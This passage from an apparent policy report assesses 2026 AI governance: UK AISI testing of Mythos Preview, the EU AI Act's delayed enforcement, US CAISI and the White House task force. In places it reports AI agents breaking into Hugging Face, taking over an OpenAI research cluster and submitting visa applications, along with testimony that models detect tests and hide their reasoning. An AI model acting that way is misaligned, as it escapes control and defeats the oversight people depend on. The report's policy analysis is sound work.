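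AISI has no legal power to demand access to models and relies on developers to provide it. If a developer doesn't offer an updated version of a model for testing, AISI may not know that its published results are out of date. For example, the later version of Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones twice as often as the version AISI had tested first, although Anthropic had not released a new model.

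AISI cannot repair anyone's network either. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is building a national AI-powered cyber defence, but ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* notes that it may take five years. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling at the rate AISI gave in February, it would double more than 12 times in that period.

### How much time the restricted release bought

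Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that keeping Mythos Preview private would help for long. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it unobserved, and its developer can't take it back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

AISI estimated the lag by finding which older closed models an open one could match. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the longer ranges it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. That gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, at about $46 for a full attempt at The Last Ones.

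If Mythos Preview had followed this pattern, an open model would have matched it between early August and early November. That doesn't seem to have happened. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would repeat the jump of April 2026. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the best open model yet at offensive hacking but was far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. In the second half of November, Zvi still saw no open model in the class of Claude Fable, the version of Anthropic's Mythos-level models with safeguards for general use. He was comparing general ability, which is only indirect evidence about hacking. Still, the head start over open models has probably lasted more than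 seven months.

Competing closed models caught up much sooner. GPT-5.5 appeared the same month as Mythos Preview and completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as Mythos Preview did at first. Anthropic could restrict only its own model, so keeping these abilities away from criminals now also depended on how well OpenAI controlled the use of GPT-5.5. A closed model at least lets its developer watch for misuse and ban customers. Anthropic expected many more companies to reach the same level within 6 to 12 months of June, and warned that some might release their models without adequate safeguards.

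The restriction was worthwhile for organisations that could use the time. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws before the public had a comparable tool from Anthropic, whereas a general release in April would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders. Volunteer maintainers gained much less, because they received reports faster than they could handle them. In June Anthropic planned to move its support gradually from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and installing patches. Doing that from the start, with far more than $4 million for open-source security, would probably have used the time better.

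## The EU AI Act's timetable against the pace of AI

The UK AI Security Institute could test Claude Mythos Preview only because Anthropic let it. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to general-purpose models, examine them, order their developers to fix problems, and fine developers that refuse. The Commission could not use these powers until August 2, 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law and almost four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

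### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes how the Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by the harm they could do. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Chatbots and deepfakes have to be identifiable as AI, and most other systems face few obligations. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose a systemic risk, meaning they could cause harm on a large scale.

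| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states reach a deal |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the Act, which enters into force on August 1 |
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
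| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses begin (originally August 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products begin (originally August 2027) |

The 2021 draft regulated AI systems by their intended use. Software for screening job applicants fitted this approach easily, but a model that could write essays, program and answer medical questions had no single intended use. ChatGPT came out a week before the member states agreed on their version of the law, which left the details for general-purpose AI until later. Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The December deal kept binding rules, and the final text and votes took another six months.

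The lawmakers then phased in the duties so that companies could adapt and the Commission could set up its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. They also wanted a code of practice to explain the duties. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and other groups, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Act called for the code by May 2, 2025, but the code came out on July 10, just over three weeks before the duties began. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. This extension matters little for the most advanced models, because developers replace them within months.

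### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The high-risk rules depend on harmonised standards, technical documents that explain how to meet a legal requirement. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in 2023, but the bodies missed their April 2025 deadline.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay itself, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

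The official reasons for the delay are that standards were late and member states were slow to set up their national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A New York Times report, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), also blames fears about competitiveness for slowing the Act. Both explanations are plausible. The first standard did not appear in the EU's Official Journal until autumn 2026, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it covers only quality management, one of the many requirements for high-risk systems. But missing standards alone didn't force the EU to delay by 16 months, and fears about competitiveness probably made a long delay easier to accept.

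The delay will have effects after December 2027, because a high-risk system that is on the market before its new deadline generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells recruitment software in 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties by leaving the software largely unchanged, although few AI products stay unchanged for long.

### How much AI could improve in the meantime

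METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how far AI can advance between two dates in the Act. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, the horizon would double 3.7 times in the 26 months from adoption to enforcement, growing about 13-fold. At the more recent doubling time of four months, it would double 6.5 times and grow about 90-fold.

| Period | Months | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
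|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for general-purpose models to enforcement | 12 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| Postponement of the duties for high-risk uses | 16 | 4.9-fold | 16-fold |
| Adoption to enforcement | 26 | 13-fold | 90-fold |
| Adoption to the duties for high-risk uses | 42 | 64-fold | 1,450-fold |

METR's measurements support the faster pace for the first of these periods, since the longest measured horizon had already grown at least sevenfold by March 2026. The last row is much less certain because it assumes a trend in software tasks will continue until the end of 2027.

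None of these numbers measures how outdated the law is, because a legal duty doesn't have to change whenever models can do longer tasks. A chatbot must identify itself as a machine however long it can work on a task, and an employer that rejects applicants unfairly does the same harm whichever model it uses.

The more ambitious defence is that the Act regulates how developers manage risk, so its rules can apply to models nobody foresaw. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called the Act a "durable framework" when enforcement began, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Act's history supports part of this. The 2021 draft, which focused on particular uses, had a serious gap within 19 months. The later chapter on general-purpose models has held up better. The Commission had identified four main dangers: loss of control,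 cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved two of them.

### The parts that are meant to adapt

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, about half of what outsiders estimate for GPT-4. This threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computing power it will use. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer in August 2026 could match what 10^25 operations achieved in June 2024 with about an eleventh of the computing power, well under the threshold.

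That may not matter, because the Act defines systemic risk mainly by comparison with the most advanced models of the time, and a model that matches the best of 2024 is no longer among them. By that definition, the threshold will cover too many models. Negele and colleagues also estimate that the computing power used in training grows about fivefold a year, so more and more models will exceed it, and the AI Office will have to supervise them or explain why it needn't. The threshold also counts only the computing power used in training. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that developers can now also improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power when people use it.

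The Commission can correct these faults without waiting for a new law. It can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, including after an alert from its panel of scientists, and a developer can argue that a larger one should not count. It can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by the legislators. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows almost threefold in those six months. The Omnibus, which mostly changed dates, took eight months from proposal to law, long enough for the horizon to grow fourfold.

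Delegated acts can update a number or the list of high-risk uses, but a new ban needs new legislation. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot Grok to make sexually explicit images, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts. That investigation used a different law, which covers online platforms. The AI Act's own ban on systems that make such images without consent came through the Omnibus and took effect on December 2, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Eleven months is fast for EU legislation, and it was possible partly because a suitable bill was already under negotiation.

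The Code of Practice goes furthest in regulating process. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, who must write a safety framework, assess their models against it, and keep it up to date. The code therefore doesn't need a new test for every new ability. Matthieu Delescluse, who heads the responsible unit at the AI Office, said in early 2026 that the Commission has ways to make companies use the most advanced evaluation methods, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

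Companies don't have to sign the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The law still binds Meta, but the AI Office has to judge its compliance some other way.

A greater weakness is that a flexible rule leaves much of the judgement to the developer. OpenAI's framework, for instance, left the company to decide whether Astra's safeguards were good enough. Requiring every company to have such a document doesn't change that unless a regulator challenges what the company writes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU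 to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Rules about process may well last longer than rules about products, but enforcing them takes more expert staff.

### The AI Office's staff

A3, the unit that supervises the most advanced models, is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its staff at 36 just before enforcement began. Tportal, citing Politico, gives 37, and the New York Times later reported about 40. Most of the AI Office's employees do other work. The office has around 125 in total, according to the AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, or 145 according to a Commission official cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

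AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The existing unit is almost exactly that size, so AP may have been describing the same people.

The unit had two years to prepare between the Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement, and it had no permanent head for most of that time. Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole AI Office, ran the unit from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, while the unit was overseeing the Code of Practice. Delescluse took over in January 2026. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy, but had not worked directly on AI safety. Hiring specialists is slow because the EU's fixed pay scales are well below salaries at AI companies.

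An AI researcher told Dagens PS that the work would probably need more than 150 people. Eight think tanks want 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a brief Czech summary of their letter. Software can do some of the testing, so staff numbers don't have to grow as fast as AI capabilities. But METR, with about 30 people and no law to enforce, spent much of 2026 struggling to measure the newest models. A3 has to assess the safety work of every developer with a systemic-risk model sold in Europe, and be ready to defend its conclusions in court.

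A new panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office and the national authorities, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is lead scientific adviser. Other parts of the system were still getting organised after enforcement began. The Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure only on November 16.

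More staff would not solve the problem of access. AFP reports that it took the EU months to test Mythos, because the US government had placed export controls on Anthropic's models. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a company for withholding a model, but it has much less leverage when the company's own government forbids sharing the model.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

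The AI Office began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies before the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were sent on August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29 and describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the office's informal talks on compliance.

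When the Commission requests information, it has to state the legal basis and set a deadline, and it can fine a company for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can also order safety measures, restrict the model or take it off the European market, and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

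By November, all the leading companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. On November 6 it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk adds that the Office asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

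Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays an earlier Euronews report that linked the Commission's requests to the break-ins. But according to Virkkunen, the August questions were general and the specific ones came in November. If so, the Commission asked the specific questions three and a half months after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and it released the next version 11 days later.

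Virkkunen admitted that the Commission lacked a full picture of the incidents, even though the two companies had sent the reports the Act requires. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She thought that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If so, a regulator can hardly know more than the developers unless it has its own staff inside them. She mentioned formal investigations only as a possible next step.

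This caution may be justified, because the Commission needs a solid record before it fines a large American company, particularly when Donald Trump has already accused the EU of "robbing" US firms over a fine against Google. But a slow start may lead developers to think the Commission will rarely use its powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped organise an appeal for firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years", and four months in, the only steps made public are requests for information.

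The law may also be unclear about testing, where it would matter most. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts have questioned how far the Commission's powers extend. The Commission's reading is easier to defend for a model that later goes on sale than for one a company keeps to itself. A developer facing a large fine would have a strong incentive to challenge that reading in court, which could take years.

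### Is Europe prepared for AGI?

The AI Act is only part of Europe's preparation. In a December 2025 study published by the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele and colleagues ask whether Europe is ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

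The study is a narrative literature review. Negele and colleagues read about 300 papers and reports between July and November 2025, and kept searching until new ones added little. They then assessed Europe in three areas: whether its governments can follow frontier AI, how strong its position in the AI industry is, and whether its strategies are coherent and well funded. They prioritised relevant and credible sources but did not use a formula to combine the evidence, so another team could weigh it differently. They also restricted the core review to publications in English, which is a limitation because most European governments write their plans in other languages.

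The researchers found that awareness of frontier AI is uneven. Europe has no leading frontier developer, so officials often depend on outsiders for information and find it hard to judge technical claims. Britain has built considerable expertise at AISI, while similar bodies on the continent are still developing. Germany does not take part in important international forums on AI safety. The researchers call the EU AI Office "comparatively well-staffed" but say it has a narrow mandate and a fairly small budget. This is consistent with the later complaints about A3, because an office can be larger than its counterparts and still have too few people for the most advanced models.

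Their findings on capacity are bleaker. European models trail American and Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 75% in the United States, and its start-ups attract 6% of global venture funding for AI. Europe's main leverage is ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, but using that leverage could provoke Europe's partners. Responsibility for AI strategy is spread across Commission departments and national governments. Member states control their own defence and intelligence and have no clear way to act together, and the need for consensus slows the EU in a crisis.

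Much of this concerns competitiveness rather than readiness for danger. A European frontier developer would give officials better information and more bargaining power, but would also be another company to supervise. The findings on awareness and joint decisions are more relevant to an emergency. The study's concern about access to foreign models proved justified within months, when US export controls delayed the EU's tests of Mythos.

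The researchers recommend that the Commission's president order an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. A person with political authority and technical credibility would lead it, finish it within months, and present it to the heads of government. It would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI without becoming dependent on others, how its societies can prepare for lost jobs and new security threats, and how to strengthen international rules. It would also specify which tasks belong to the EU and which to its member states.

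Although time is short, the researchers call for another report because they think European governments first need a shared set of assumptions. They argue that mistakes would be expensive, whether Europe invests too early or fails to secure access to important models. That is reasonable for industrial policy, where a wrong decision could waste billions. It is less convincing for hiring evaluators or agreeing whom to call in an emergency. The EU could do both while the report is being written, since they are cheap and would be useful on almost any forecast.

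## The United States federal government and the states

Most frontier AI developers are in the United States, and hardly any are in the European Union, which has a law for frontier AI. Congress has never required developers to show the government a model before they release it. A sudden advance would probably happen in the United States, and researchers from different political camps have asked whether federal officials would notice it and know what to do.

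### Three assessments of the federal government

In 2024, while Joe Biden was president, *AI Emergency Preparedness* by Wasil and colleagues examined whether the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three possible emergencies. In the first, a powerful AI system escapes human control. In the second, a foreign actor steals such a system's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy. In the third, users get around a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. The researchers found potential gaps in the government's preparedness. They borrowed their approach from fields such as counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials have to prepare without knowing when a threat will come or what form it will take. Two years later, OpenAI's agents produced a mild version of the first emergency when they attacked Hugging Face.

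Egan, Michaels and Withers published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* in November 2025 with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence. They accept the Trump administration's view that heavy regulation could hold back American AI, but argue that a disaster could hold it back for longer, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. They want the government to be able to anticipate new dangers, change its policies quickly, and contain incidents.

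The America First Policy Institute, founded by former officials from Trump's first administration, is much closer to the president. In its March brief, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) praises the administration's record at length but still concludes that the federal government is "not fully prepared for the AI revolution". His main example is the shortage of electricity for data centres. Mahmood thinks a small office that tracked the growth of computing power could have predicted the shortage years in advance, but the government had no such office.

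Egan and colleagues and Mahmood mostly agree about the problem. The people who understand frontier models work for a handful of companies, and the government struggles to hire them. In 2025 most federal technical staff could earn at most $195,200 a year, while Mahmood puts the median pay of a software engineer in the AI industry above $500,000. An expert who leaves an AI company for the government may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Agencies can already skip many of the usual hiring rules for AI jobs, but this only helps once suitable people apply.

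Pay may not be the only obstacle to recruiting technical staff. In December 2025 the administration announced the U.S. Tech Force, which places about 1,000 technical specialists in federal agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. Expressing interest requires no commitment, and few of these people could have been experts in frontier AI, but the response suggests that a fixed term and a clear purpose attract people who are not drawn to a federal career.

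Mahmood proposes adding a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private-sector jobs. The reserve could bring in up-to-date knowledge quickly, but it would be less suitable for testing models, because an engineer who spends the rest of the year at an AI company is a poor judge of that company's products.

The two think tanks differ more over what the government should be ready for. Much of Mahmood's brief is about buying and using AI faster, which is different from preparing for dangerous capabilities. He also wants government forecasters to look for regulations that could slow AI down, so that officials can remove them in time. Some of his proposals serve both purposes. In 2025, the US military command for the Middle East acquired 28 advanced AI chips for its classified network, and its chief data officer knew of no other part of the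 Defense Department with as many. Commercial data centres had tens of thousands. An agency with so few chips on secure networks cannot use frontier models widely for secret work or test them at scale against classified threats.

They also disagree about how to get information from the companies. Mahmood relies on voluntary, confidential reports. Egan and colleagues expect companies to share less as openness becomes more expensive, and want officials to draft a plan now for compulsory testing and information sharing, to use if the voluntary system fails. They also recommend legal protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare break-in supports their caution about voluntary reporting.

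### CAISI, the government's testing centre

Both think tanks want to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models for dangers to national security. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that on September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows.

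CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees when Mahmood wrote his brief. He lists 15 tasks that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it, from testing models for help with biological weapons to organising a hackathon. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, receives. That fits Mahmood's figure of $30 million in total since the centre was founded in 2024. He thinks it needs $50 million to $100 million a year, partly because testing frontier models takes a lot of computing power.

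CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. Staff have left as well. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. AISI, by comparison, published its results for Mythos Preview within weeks.

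No law establishes CAISI or gives it the right to examine a model, so it depends on agreements with developers, including OpenAI and xAI. AISI also relies on voluntary access, but it has far more money to make itself useful to the companies. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the text. Outsiders therefore could not tell how early CAISI would see a model, or what would happen if it found something alarming.

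The White House has been taking more control of CAISI. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, the administration planned in October to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told AP that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

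Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. In an emergency, it would help if test results reached decision-makers quickly. The arrangement would be less worrying if CAISI still published its results, since outsiders could then see whether decisions matched the evidence.

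The government as a whole has stronger powers than CAISI. Its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 showed that it can act forcefully against a particular model, even without a law on frontier AI. But export controls are meant to keep technology out of foreign hands, and are poorly suited to dangers from a model that an American company is testing internally. Officials also need someone to tell them which models are dangerous. If two or three developers released major models in the same month, a centre of CAISI's size would probably have to choose which to evaluate.

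### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that, under the accord, outside auditors will assess the safety of the companies' systems and the executives will meet regularly to agree on best practices. An Associated Press report from the day of the signing adds that the accord covers internal controls and a committee of each company's board.

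Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means it creates no legal duty. A company that ignores it risks bad publicity and the president's anger. It might also face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue companies whose public promises mislead customers. But it would be hard to prove that a promise as general as following best practice had misled anyone.

The outside audits are the most useful part of the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to accept scrutiny from METR and other evaluators, and the audits could extend it to companies that have done much less. Their value will depend on who picks the auditors, what the auditors may see, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. The companies' own schemes have differed widely on all three points, and an accord without a common standard allows audits that reveal very little.

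### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate federal policy on AI. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes Clayton as a Wall Street lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

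The committee's members are officials who already have demanding jobs, but they are in some ways suited to work on preparedness. Clayton has access to intelligence on foreign AI programmes, Ferguson can investigate companies, and Kupor controls several of the hiring rules that Mahmood wants to loosen.

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026. The charter gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. At the recent pace, METR's time horizon would roughly double in that period. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

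At that meeting the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks, and "model control and accountability". It also set up committees, and CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists one on reporting and response under Michael, one on critical infrastructure under Kupor, and one on law enforcement under Ferguson. Michael's committee is to work out how developers can warn the government early about break-ins and other failures. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules, and Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

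By its meeting on November 12, the Force was working on national standards for reporting AI incidents. It also discussed how to persuade banks, energy companies and other essential services to disclose attacks without fear of legal trouble. This builds on a plan the administration announced in July to bring AI developers and essential services together to share information about software flaws (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

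Such sharing depends on a 2015 law that protects companies when they exchange information about digital threats. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the law was due to expire in December 2026. Renewing it would probably help defenders more than creating a new committee, because companies that fear lawsuits may not share information even if the White House encourages them to.

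Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, adds that the Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. If that is right, this resembles the protection that Australia's parliamentary committee proposed, but the committee would also make reporting mandatory. When reporting is optional, a company can still stay silent to avoid bad publicity.

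After two months, the Force has given federal AI policy a clear leader and told companies what it expects of them. It has not yet given the government any new legal power, and its emergency response plans will matter more than its meetings.

### Why the administration opposes binding rules

Trump has called warnings of AI doom a hoax, but some of his officials take the dangers more seriously and still oppose new rules. They mainly argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal. He thinks a country that leads can deal with the technology's dangers, including ones nobody has identified yet, better than a country facing an adversary with more advanced AI.

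Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that Chinese models can be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but come without guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). If rules greatly delayed American models or made them harder to use, customers might switch to models with fewer protections.

Bessent also thinks responsibility belongs to the people who build the systems and understand them best. When an interviewer mentioned that AI executives were asking for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." The administration considers existing law enforcement sufficient to deal with criminals who misuse AI.

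This position has some merit. The history of the EU AI Act shows that binding rules can take a long time to arrive and that a draft can quickly go out of date. Egan and colleagues agree that early rules would have to rest partly on projections, but they think waiting for complete evidence would be worse because safeguards also take time to develop.

The race with China is a good argument against rules that would hold American developers back for a long time. It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to report break-ins, because reporting would hardly slow anyone down. Bessent's advice to slow down also does not address the collective action problem that Anthropic described when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that problem within the United States, though not with China.

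Another weakness of relying on existing law enforcement is that prosecutors generally act after the harm is done. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Congress after the elections

On September 30, the day after the executives signed the accord, the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, chaired by Republican Josh Hawley, held a hearing on AI. One witness, Kokotajlo, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a 50% chance that companies will have automated the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028.

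Kokotajlo warned that it is becoming harder to notice when an AI system has the wrong goals. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting better at the hacking skills they would need to hide their actions. He reminded the senators how little OpenAI had let METR investigate. He compared it to visiting Jurassic Park after a worker's death without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.

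Kokotajlo asked Congress for much more openness from the industry, which is close to what Egan and colleagues recommend. He also asked it to redirect computing power away from the race to automate AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested a figure such as 10%. This would slow the race and free up capacity for customers and safety research. But it would be hard to enforce, because a government would have to define AI research and then check how each company uses its computers, which CAISI could not do with its current staff.

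The elections of November 3 gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Voters cared most about high prices, corruption and the war with Iran, but AI also mattered. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions on data centres. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue. He cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if they slow development.

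Trump can still veto any bill. The table uses Wiblin's seat counts and assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes in favour.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcome a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 250 | Up to 40 |

Winning over four Republican senators seems feasible, since Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have all pushed for action on AI. Overriding a veto would be much harder, and Wiblin expects that any bill with enough support to survive one would be too weak to be of much use. Trump has left some room for negotiation. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes his promise to become "Mr. Veto", followed by "and then at some point we'll probably make deals". The journalist Shakeel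 Hashim predicts that a bill on frontier models will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might even sign it.

Wiblin describes several ways to make progress despite the veto. Congress could start with measures both parties like, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights from Chinese theft. Large majorities may also support whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress. Lawmakers could put money for CAISI into a bill the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Given how little the centre receives now, this could be among the cheapest improvements. The Senate can also question and reject nominees for important posts.

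Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony without the president's consent. They could ask AI companies what models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have left embarrassing safety results unpublished. They could also request a full account of how AI agents took over a research cluster at OpenAI. A new Congress could therefore make the government better informed within weeks of taking office, long before it could pass a law.

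Testimony under oath does not guarantee useful answers. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified before Congress, he reportedly said mostly that he did not know or could not remember, according to thezvi in *AI #197*. The journalist Casey Newton points to social media as a warning. People debated how to regulate it for years after 2016, but Congress never passed meaningful rules, and judges and juries ended up doing most of the regulating.

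Even if a law passed early in 2027, an agency would have to write detailed rules and hire people before it could enforce them. If this took 13 months, half as long as the EU needed, enforcement would begin around the spring of 2028, several months before the date by which Kokotajlo estimates a 50% chance that AI research will be automated. AI companies are unlikely to slow down in the meantime. Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts expect spending on AI to remain strong in 2027 despite the election results.

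### What the states require

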